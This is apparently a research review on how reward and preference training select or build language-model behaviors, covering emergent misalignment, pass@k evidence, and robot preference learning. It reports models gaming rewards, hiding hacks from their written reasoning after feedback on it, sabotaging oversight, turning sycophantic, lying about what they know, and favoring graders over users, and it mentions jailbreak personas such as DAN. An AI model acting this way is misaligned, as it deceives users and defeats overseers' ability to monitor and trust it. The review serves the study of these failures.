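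Another result fits the idea that reward strengthens what a model already does. After reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas after supervised training the two corresponding versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training examples. If a model already writes more harmful replies, there are more of them for the reward to strengthen.

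Some of the retrained reasoning models described the character they were playing in their written reasoning. These descriptions included a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" and DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character that internet users invented to get around chatbots' restrictions.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested which could change the model's behavior. Ten stood out, and the strongest corresponded to a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better.

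This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened something the model had learned earlier. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning built nothing new, since an autoencoder trained on pretraining text would tend to miss features that first appear during fine-tuning.

#### Why the request changes the lesson

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model, in which flawed code is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 95 percent to a competent, honest assistant, 4 percent to a careless one and 1 percent to a malicious one. Suppose also that these assistants would write a security hole into 0.1, 20 and 50 percent of simple coding tasks, respectively. After one insecure example, Bayes' rule gives the honest assistant a probability of 7 percent, the careless one 57 percent and the malicious one 36 percent.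 After two, the malicious assistant is the most likely, at 61 percent, because it fits the data best. It also has opinions about humanity that were not in the coding data.

The same reasoning applies to a harmless example that Marks and colleagues describe. A model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

If this explanation is right, trainers should be able to prevent the effect by changing what the examples imply. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues described a way to do this, called inoculation prompting, in separate 2025 papers. Trainers reword the training prompts so that the user asks for the unwanted behavior. When the user asks for insecure code, all three assistants would write it, so the example is no longer evidence for malice. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way doesn't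 become broadly misaligned, even though it learns to write the same code.

A developer who accidentally trained a model on flawed code would want it to still behave decently outside programming. The training data contain only code, so they fit a decent model and a malicious one equally well. Rewording the prompts was enough to keep the decent character in place, and Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless training samples. The decent character was evidently still available. For such a developer, emergent misalignment would therefore be a feedback failure, if "feedback" is taken loosely to include demonstrations.

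#### How broad the substitute is

Feedback that misses the intended behavior doesn't always select broad misalignment. When a model learned to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment, though deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

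An undated post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, describes a narrower kind of spread. Fine-tuning on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where it did serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where cheating meant evading oversight. The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the increases could reflect a habit of cheating on such tasks rather than a wider change of character.

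### Feedback on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. The text is useful only if training doesn't teach the model to leave things out. Google measured this effect of training in a run where feedback acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

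If the 26 percent rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61 percent drop would then be a change in vocabulary. The report also describes a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the direct feedback probably caused the drop.

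Trainers want solutions without shortcuts, but feedback on the reasoning seems to have favored solutions without visible shortcuts, which include both honest solutions and silent hacks. Silent hacks were also easy to reach, since the model was already producing them at the start of training. This is a failure of the feedback's scoring, but some tasks may also have been too hard for the model to solve honestly, in which case there may have been no honest solutions for the feedback to select.

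### What people reward in conversation

Human ratings can also favor a substitute for the intended behavior. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to chatbot replies. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings with DPO. Another also learned a separate code for each person to adapt to individual tastes.

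Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned to talk with both fine-tuned versions, an unmodified Llama model, and one that received a description of the user in its prompt. They compared the models without knowing which was which, and spent at least two minutes on each conversation topic.

The participants preferred the fine-tuned versions to the other two. Adapting to individuals made surprisingly little difference compared with pooling everyone's ratings. But fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. Their responses also got longer, even though the original study had told its chatbots to stay under 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

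Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in a short test but may suffer from them over months of use. A rating given right after a conversation can't distinguish a reply that helped from one that only felt good. The unmodified Llama model was less sycophantic than its fine-tuned versions, so it could already give less flattering replies, and feedback again failed to select them.

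It is also hard to notice, because the usual check on preference training is to ask people which model they prefer, and here they preferred the fine-tuned models. A simulated panel would have favored them too. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it ranked the models in the same overall order, although it predicted individual judgments poorly.

### What rankings leave out

Raters who can only say which of two replies is better may not convey enough, even if they notice every important difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A improves only on one prompt, where it corrects a dangerous medical error, a correction worth 100 points to the user. Model B improves only on the other two, by 0.2 points each. A ranking records two wins for B and one for A, although A is far more valuable overall.

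They prove that no training method that relies only on such rankings can always find the best feasible model. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the pretrained model, a constraint that a KL penalty also enforces. Two developers with different priorities can produce identical rankings while needing different models, so any such method will choose the wrong model for one of them. This doesn't mean that rankings usually fail.

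If training could produce any model, complete rankings would be enough, because the model could give the top-ranked reply to every prompt. A limited repertoire forces trade-offs in which improving the answer to one prompt means accepting a worse answer to another. The best substitute then depends on the strength of each preference, which rankings don't record.

Such trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a DPO run on 100 test examples and found that the overall loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The training had no information about which examples mattered most, so these were not necessarily the least important.

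The Bradley–Terry model is meant to infer the strength of a preference from how often people agree on it. But nearly everyone would prefer a reply with a spelling mistake corrected, just as they would prefer one with dangerous medical advice removed, so the two improvements would look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so the rate of agreement on a pair can't be measured.

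Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better reply. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, which took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simple rankings would have. In one example, the losing reply to a question about data structures was just an error message, and the rater valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both replies correctly explained what a nuclear family is, and the rater valued the improvement at 0.13.

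A model trained on the payments predicted unseen payments with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on rankings. This is encouraging, although the first model was tested on the same kind of label it had learned from. Training with payments also improved scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended chat requests.

If data is unlimited and payments are proportional to value, maximizing the average predicted payment selects the best feasible model. But the method doesn't help with differences that raters can't see, because they wouldn't pay to exchange one polite reply about retraining for another that looks just as good.

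### A shortcut that wins only in some runs

Search failures are harder to find in the literature because researchers have to show both that a model could have learned the target and that the reward favored it. Soubki and colleagues came close to showing both in one experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt also mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

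The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, with three runs at each level. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, to see whether the answer changed with the suggestion.

At 75 and 90 percent, two of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. One of the three did so at 50 percent, and none did at 10 or 25 percent. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly.

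Calculating the answer earned more reward than copying at every level, and the control runs showed that a model of this size could learn to calculate. Yet runs with the same settings produced different habits, which suggests that chance early in training determined which one the model learned.

The training method offers a plausible explanation. It samples eight replies to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight get the same reward. When the suggestion is right, copying and calculating get the same reward. At the 90 percent level, only about 160 of the 1,600 training questions in a run would have had a wrong suggestion. If a model had drifted so far toward copying that it calculated in just 1 percent of its replies, only about 12 of those 160 groups would contain a calculated answer. Training would therefore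 rarely reinforce calculating, even though the reward still favored it.

Soubki and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they use only three runs per level. The case also borders on a feedback failure, since the reward could separate the two habits on only one question in ten. Still, it's a reason not to conclude that the target was never there just because a substitute won, since another run with the same data might have found it.

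### Training a model to deny what it knows

The persona selection model also predicts substitutes that researchers have tested less. Developers sometimes want an assistant to withhold information, such as confidential instructions from a company that uses it. They could reward "I can't say" or "I don't know". Both replies protect the information, so a scorer that checks only for leaks would rate them equally.

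However, the two replies imply different things about the speaker. An honest assistant that has the information can say it isn't able to share it, but would not claim ignorance. If training rewards "I don't know" when the answer is in the prompt, the characters that fit best are one that didn't read the prompt and one that is willing to lie. Because the rest of training rewards careful reading, the liar is the closest available match. On Marks and colleagues' account, that willingness to lie could then appear in conversations unrelated to secrets.

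Training an assistant to deny having emotions could have a similar effect. The effect would depend on which character the network models the Assistant as, not on whether AI systems feel anything. Most of the speakers the network learned from were people, and a person who denies having any emotions is usually hiding them. So the training might favor a character that conceals its inner states over one that has none. This prediction is less certain than the one about secrets, because fiction also has many robots and computers that truthfully say they feel nothing, and a network could model the Assistant on one of those.

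A model can easily produce honest alternatives in both cases, so if the prediction is right, these feedback failures would be especially avoidable. To test the prediction directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same confidential material, one to say "I don't know" and the other to say "I can't say", and then compare how often each lies about something else.

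## Can repeated feedback build a behavior that was absent?

Developers rarely give feedback just once. A reinforcement learning run can last hundreds of rounds, and the attempts in each round come from a slightly different model than those in the round before. A behavior the starting model would practically never show could therefore turn up in round 300. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether this happens in language models. Most of their evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds.

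If training only makes existing successes more common, the trained model should do better when k is small, and the starting model should catch up as k grows. If training adds something, part of the gap should remain. The hard part is deciding when k is large enough. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 10:

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
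|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 81% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% |

Someone who stopped at 64 attempts would probably conclude that training had taught the model to solve the problem, but after 10,000 they would conclude that the model could solve it all along. Most of the studies below stop between 16 and 128 attempts.

### The evidence for selection

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their base models. The trained models did better when each model had few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models matched or beat them at large k. A base model can overtake its trained version only if training has lowered the success rate on some problems. According to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) by Sun, Cao and colleagues, Yue's group also analyzed coverage and perplexity (how well a model predicts a text),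 and those analyses also suggested that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues dispute that conclusion.

Verma (2026) reports the same crossover in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book. The test used 30 math problems to compare Qwen3-14B with a copy trained for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained copy was 2.1 percentage points ahead with one attempt per problem and about 4.8 points ahead with 4 to 16. With 64 attempts, it solved 19 problems while the original solved 20 (0.633 versus 0.667).

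A difference of one problem isn't evidence of a decline. It matters more that the ten problems the base model failed stayed unsolved after training. But with only ten problems, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none solved even if training had made a quarter of such problems solvable. Verma calls the result decisive only for this setup. Verma also canceled a longer training run because of it, so nobody knows what more training would have done.

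To find where training changed the model, Verma scored 2,048 tokens of math text under both the base and trained versions. The half of the tokens where the base model was least certain accounted for 99.8 percent of the change, and the 5 percent where it was least certain accounted for about half. This fits the idea that training settles choices the model was already undecided about. However, the base model wrote all of the text, so the measurement couldn't detect reasoning that only the trained model would produce.

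*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 grade-school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model had failed each problem in a single attempt, in which it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers instead sampled it randomly 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent. It could therefore already solve these problems before training. The informative cases would be problems that the base model fails in all 64 attempts and the trained version solves.

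Another experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence for selection. A short training run on a related 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5 to 17.5 percent. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. When they steered the untrained model along the directions that training had strengthened, 19.2 percent of its answers were both correct and in the required format. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the model marking its final answer so that the grader could find it. A further 2,000 steps of training improved the reasoning itself more, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30 to 40.8 percent.

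### A puzzle language that no model had seen

To test whether feedback can build a behavior that was absent, researchers need a task that pretraining could not have covered. Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players route robots according to the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. In the type of puzzle they studied most closely, a program must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colors, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

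The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it with GRPO, which provides no training signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. When only programs that passed every test case earned a reward, the model did not improve.

They then gave partial credit, making the reward equal to the share of test cases passed. Scores improved at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 0.01 percent. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs were complete solutions. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved essentially the whole family. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for a network's abrupt generalization after a long period without visible progress.

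Some of this improvement may have come from finding very rare successes. Each training step used 768 attempts, so the 450-step plateau included about 346,000. Even if only one in 10,000 succeeded, training would have had about 35 complete programs to strengthen. The starting model was tested on only 12,800 attempts, which can't rule out that it would have found a solution in a million attempts. But training without partial credit made no progress, so partial credit evidently brought complete solutions within reach. With a budget of 128 attempts, this was construction. Li and Liu call this kind of case barrier-crossing discovery.

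The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and leveled off, and no complete solution ever appeared. Practice on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the target family without partial credit, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles about reading colors as binary numbers did not. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, since the color-matching puzzles and the target puzzles both require finding a pattern within a tape.

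They also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using six basic kinds of problem. Its success rate on certain new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, rose from almost zero to 60 to 70 percent. It stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of insight, such as recognizing a perfectly periodic path. In this experiment, at least, training helped the model combine parts much more than it helped it produce a new kind of solution.

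### Agents that search for information

Agents that use tools may have more room to learn, because success depends on a series of actions. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to search document collections. They trained one version in three rounds on biomedical questions that call for a short report, collecting new attempts in each round. Its average score rose from 66 to 85, and the trained agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

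*KARL* describes this as solving, in two attempts, problems that the base model cannot solve in sixteen. The measurement doesn't quite support that, because it scores each report by how many of the expected points it covers. A higher best score may mean a fuller report on a question that the base model could already partly answer.

A second test used questions with a single right answer. After one round of training, the agent solved, at least some of the time, 37.2 percent of the questions in the training set that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The agent had not trained on those questions, which makes the result more impressive. Still, a model that solves a question 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of failing it sixteen times in a row, and a 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in the next sixteen attempts with no training at all. A second batch of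 attempts from the untrained model would have shown how much of the 37.2 percent was luck.

The agent improved partly because training made it better at summarizing its search history, which it has to do when the history gets too long. When the trained agent wrote the summaries for the untrained model, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 44 to 54 percent.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to agents. Its metric, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of searching. The limit T matters because some questions require a chain of searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who directed the film and then look up that person's nationality, so more attempts won't help if each allows only one search.

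They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions that required two dependent searches. With one attempt, the untrained agent did slightly better, at 36.3 percent versus 33.5 percent. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the untrained one solved 77. The trained agent did better than the untrained one only when given more attempts, the opposite of what Yue's group found. On math problems without a search tool, the trained model solved three problems that the untrained one missed and missed three that it had solved.

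The four-question lead came from five gains and one loss. If training had made no difference and each of those six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. There is stronger evidence for a difference from supervised training. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that this copy failed and failed one that it solved, a split that would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The copy also used only about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the untrained agent and 46 for the reinforcement-trained one.

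Zhai and colleagues describe their result as an expansion of capability through reweighting, which is consistent if capability is measured over a fixed number of attempts. They say the untrained agent already had the successful strategies but rarely used them, and that training made them common enough to appear within 64 attempts. Their formal definition allows unlimited attempts, which is less useful because almost every question would then be within a language model's reach.

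### What the model learned before, and which successes count

The order of training may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy further with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence.

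Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school math. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2 to 18 percent, though some runs on the early copies failed to improve. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration.

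The amount and variety of the demonstrations matter too. The study's standard fine-tuning used one solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, fine-tuning alone did better than direct reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts. Fine-tuning therefore seems to shrink the model's repertoire when the demonstrations are narrow, but can widen it when they are varied.

A rise in pass@32 doesn't show that direct training built anything new. If a solution went from appearing in one in 100 attempts to one in 10, its pass@32 would rise from 28 to 97 percent. Other results in the same study suggest that reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. Copies with a higher pass@k before training did better afterwards. On harder competition problems, direct training was less effective, and adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement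 learning much more than making the model four times as large.

The training objective may also be responsible for some of the lost variety. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the chance p that a model solves a given problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward maximizes the average of p. The method it proposes, called MaxRL, moves toward maximizing the logarithm of p instead, which can be written as a series:

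log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The term with (1 − p)ᵏ contains the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, while ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. In practice the change is small. The usual method adds up the training signals from the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, and MaxRL divides by the number of successes. A single success out of sixteen then counts for much more. This table shows how strongly each method weights a problem, depending on how often the model solves it:

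| Model's success rate on the problem | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model nearly always solves and problems it nearly always fails. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this may contribute to the falling pass@k in other studies. In the paper's tests of two Qwen3 base models on four math benchmarks, GRPO lowered pass@k at large k, while MaxRL beat the base model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. MaxRL makes better use of rare successes but does not create the first one, because with either method the model learns nothing from a problem when all sixteen attempts at it fail.

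### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when they are compared on the same terms. Base models are trained on a lot of school and competition math, so they already solve many test problems occasionally, and feedback mostly makes those successes reliable. The strongest evidence that feedback can build a new behavior comes from an invented programming language, where the model had no existing behavior to select. Long chains of searches probably fall between these two cases.

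The length of training also matters. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, about 86 percent of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps and mostly concerned format. Verma's checkpoint comes from step 200, a point at which the Manufactoria run would have looked like a complete failure. Not every plateau ends in a breakthrough, as the results on the harder puzzles show. But a short run that shows only selection is weak evidence of what a longer one would do.

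Whether more rounds of feedback help depends on how much the model still explores. Feedback can reinforce the better failures until a success appears, provided the attempts stay varied and some failures are better than others. Once the attempts have become too alike, further rounds keep scoring the same few approaches.

### Stepping stones for a robot arm

This process is easiest to see in *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method that steers robots using only preferences between their own movements. Each round has four steps:

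1. The current policy carries out the task many times.
2. The user picks the preferred attempts, for example the best 40 percent.
3. One branch of the policy trains on the preferred attempts, and another trains on all successful attempts so far.
4. A technique called classifier-free guidance combines the two branches by exaggerating the difference between them, and the combined policy makes the next batch of attempts.

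If p(τ) is the probability of a movement τ under the general branch and p⁺(τ) its probability under the preferred branch, the combined policy is ideally

p_new(τ) ∝ p(τ) · (p⁺(τ)/p(τ))ʷ

where w sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the general branch lifts an object 11 centimeters on average, the preferred branch lifts it 12, and both vary to the same degree around a bell curve. With w at 5, the value used on the robot, the new average is 16 centimeters, higher than either branch.

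In theory, repeated feedback still only reweights behaviors, so a movement with zero probability would stay at zero. Intermediate movements appear because the network generalizes. After training on lifts of 11 to 13 centimeters, it will also produce a few at 14, and the next round can select those.

A simple calculation shows why variety matters so much here. If lifts average 10 centimeters with a standard deviation of 2, the best 40 percent average 11.9. If the next batch centers on 11.9 and varies as much as the first, three rounds bring the average to 15.8 centimeters, a height that only about one in 500 of the original lifts would have reached. If each batch instead copies both the average and the smaller spread of the selected lifts, progress slows every round and the average never passes 14.4 centimeters.

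Rho and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that picks up a cube and places it on a plate. Three rounds of 50 labeled attempts raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters, enough to clear an obstacle. Three more rounds added less than a centimeter. In other tests, the arm learned to finish the task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8 and to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. The arm still completed the task more than 90 percent of the time in most rounds.

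The real arm may already have been able to produce the higher lift at the start. Rho and colleagues give its initial variation as 27.2 percent of the average, or about 2.9 centimeters. If the heights followed a bell curve, roughly one lift in 1,100 would already have reached 19.8 centimeters. A first batch of 50 would almost certainly have missed it, but a large enough batch would have included one. The simulated version is stronger evidence that feedback built a behavior that was absent. The initial variation was only 6.8 percent, and training raised the maximum height of a bowl by 65 percent. If the variation figure applies to the bowl's height, the trained height is more than nine standard deviations above the starting average, which no realistic number of samples would reach.

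With the same number of labels, *PrefPI* changed behavior more than the other methods did on two of three simulated tasks. On the third, which rewarded a larger detour on the way to an object, a method that first learns a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning produced bigger detours and a higher success rate, though it used about twice as many robot runs. Imitating the preferred attempts barely changed behavior on any of the three. But when the goal was to do an existing task more reliably, imitation did slightly better than *PrefPI* on two of three tasks.

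Stronger steering away from the starting behavior also lowered task success by 20 to 30 percent in simulation. On the detour task, where the starting policy hardly varied, success fell to about 30 percent. To test whether the lack of variety was the reason, Rho and colleagues trained two starting policies on lifts centered on 15 centimeters, one on a range of 12.5 to 17.5 centimeters and the other on a range of 14 to 16. The policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 centimeters with over 85 percent success, while the other reached about 20 centimeters and succeeded half the time.

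### Is there a similar path to honesty?

Height is an unusually convenient target because every lift has a height, any two lifts can be ranked with a ruler, and going from 11 to 12 centimeters is real progress toward 20. In the simulated experiments, a geometric score determined the rankings, so the preferences contained no mistakes.

Some parts of honesty work much the same way. An assistant that says it is 90 percent sure but is right only 60 percent of the time can gradually match its confidence to its accuracy, and trainers can measure each improvement. Trainers can also check whether it admits to errors in code or arithmetic when they know the correct answer.

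Repeated feedback can fail to build honesty when nobody can check whether replies are honest. Suppose raters reward whichever reply seems more honest. The first rounds remove clumsy lies, leaving true replies and lies that the raters miss. Both earn the same reward, so the next round doesn't favor the truth. Worse, lies that are slightly harder to detect earn slightly more, which creates a gradual path toward skilled deception, with a reward at every step. Google's small training run, in which hacks became less visible in the model's reasoning, may be an early example.

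Trainers might be able to design better intermediate steps by setting up situations in which they know the truth but the model has no indication that they do. Admitting a mistake could reduce the model's task reward slightly at first and by more later, with the trainers adding enough reward for honesty to outweigh the loss. But the Manufactoria results suggest that the intermediate steps have to draw on the same underlying skill as the target, and admitting a typo may have little in common with admitting something that would get the assistant shut down. A model might also learn to recognize the staged situations. The studies above measure abilities and movements rather than dispositions, so none of them tests these possibilities.

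### Reward-seeking that grows during training

Unlike honesty, attention to what the grader wants may be a disposition that feedback can build in small steps. A model with slightly more of it will probably receive slightly more reward on almost every task.

Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), looked for this tendency in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took versions from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

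This could be the growth of an existing tendency. Pretraining text includes many students who write what the examiner wants to read and employees who focus on the metric they are judged by. If an early version of the model occasionally acted this way, and those attempts scored a little better, ordinary selection would make the habit more common. The equation that Soubki and colleagues use requires only those two conditions.

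Trying to please graders could also be a new behavior. A student in a novel wants to please a particular teacher in a particular class. A model that works out what any grader wants, in any kind of task, and puts that ahead of its users' wishes may have a strategy that no character in its training text had. Reinforcement learning could have built that strategy in stages from familiar parts, as it did with the bouncing-ball programs.

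A rising trend fits both readings, but it could also reflect greater capability. Later versions are usually more capable, so they may have been better at applying what the researchers had taught them about the grader, even if their tendency to pursue reward hadn't increased. A low rate in the earliest version wouldn't show that the behavior was absent, because a small sample can miss a rare tendency. The trend also comes from a single training run of one model.

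*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) suggests why such a tendency would spread. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread over 100 environments, only about 10 can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

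If this is right, a common way to make models more broadly capable would also encourage reward-seeking. The framework explains how a trait spreads once a model has it, so it fits most naturally with the first reading, but it doesn't explain where the trait came from. If reward-seeking grows from a tendency already in the starting model, developers could look for that tendency and choose or prepare a model that shows less of it. If training builds it along the way, a starting model without the tendency offers much less protection, and developers would have to keep testing throughout the run.

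## How can one test for a behavior before training on feedback?

Before training on feedback, developers can check whether the starting model ever shows the behavior they want. Simpler tests need only prompts and sampled replies, while more demanding ones need labeled examples and access to the model's activations. None of these tests can prove that a behavior is absent, but some can put an upper limit on how often it appears under particular prompts.

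### Repeated sampling

The most direct test is to sample replies to the training prompts and count how many show the target behavior. If each reply shows it with probability p, the chance that none of n replies shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a developer who finds no examples in 3,000 replies can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

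| Samples without a success | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a one-in-10,000 behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A single success shows that the model can produce the behavior under those prompts, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so. One success in 1,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

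Small samples can miss rare behaviors, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The same arithmetic applies to behaviors that developers want to strengthen.

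Large samples also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63 percent of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never gave one. The Olmo result suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, since the rate would be only about one in 50,000 even if every flagged reply from that model was a mistake. A search for a very rare behavior should still include reading the flagged replies.

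### Varied prompts and worked examples

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort and can change the result completely. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, not designed to provoke harm, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one wording fails to produce a behavior in thousands of attempts, we therefore still know little about whether another wording would produce it.

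In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate what further prompts might elicit by measuring how often each tested prompt elicits a behavior and extrapolating from the most effective ones. Let p be the rate for the best prompt in a set. They find that −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the best of 100 prompts elicits a behavior once in 10,000 samples and the best of 1,000 elicits it once in 1,000, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again predicts a rate of about 0.6 percent for the best of 10,000 prompts.

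Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse tests. The method relies on the ten highest values in the smaller set. It assumes that the new prompts come from the same source, so it can't predict how a model would respond to a new kind of prompt.

Worked examples in the prompt often bring out behaviors that an instruction doesn't. But a model that succeeds with examples may fail without them, so if the training prompts contain none, the behavior may still be too rare for feedback to strengthen. The model may also be copying a surface pattern in the examples.

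#### Neighboring checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed tests that separate copying a pattern from solving the task. In one, the worked examples are arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8.

OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining. A developer who tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

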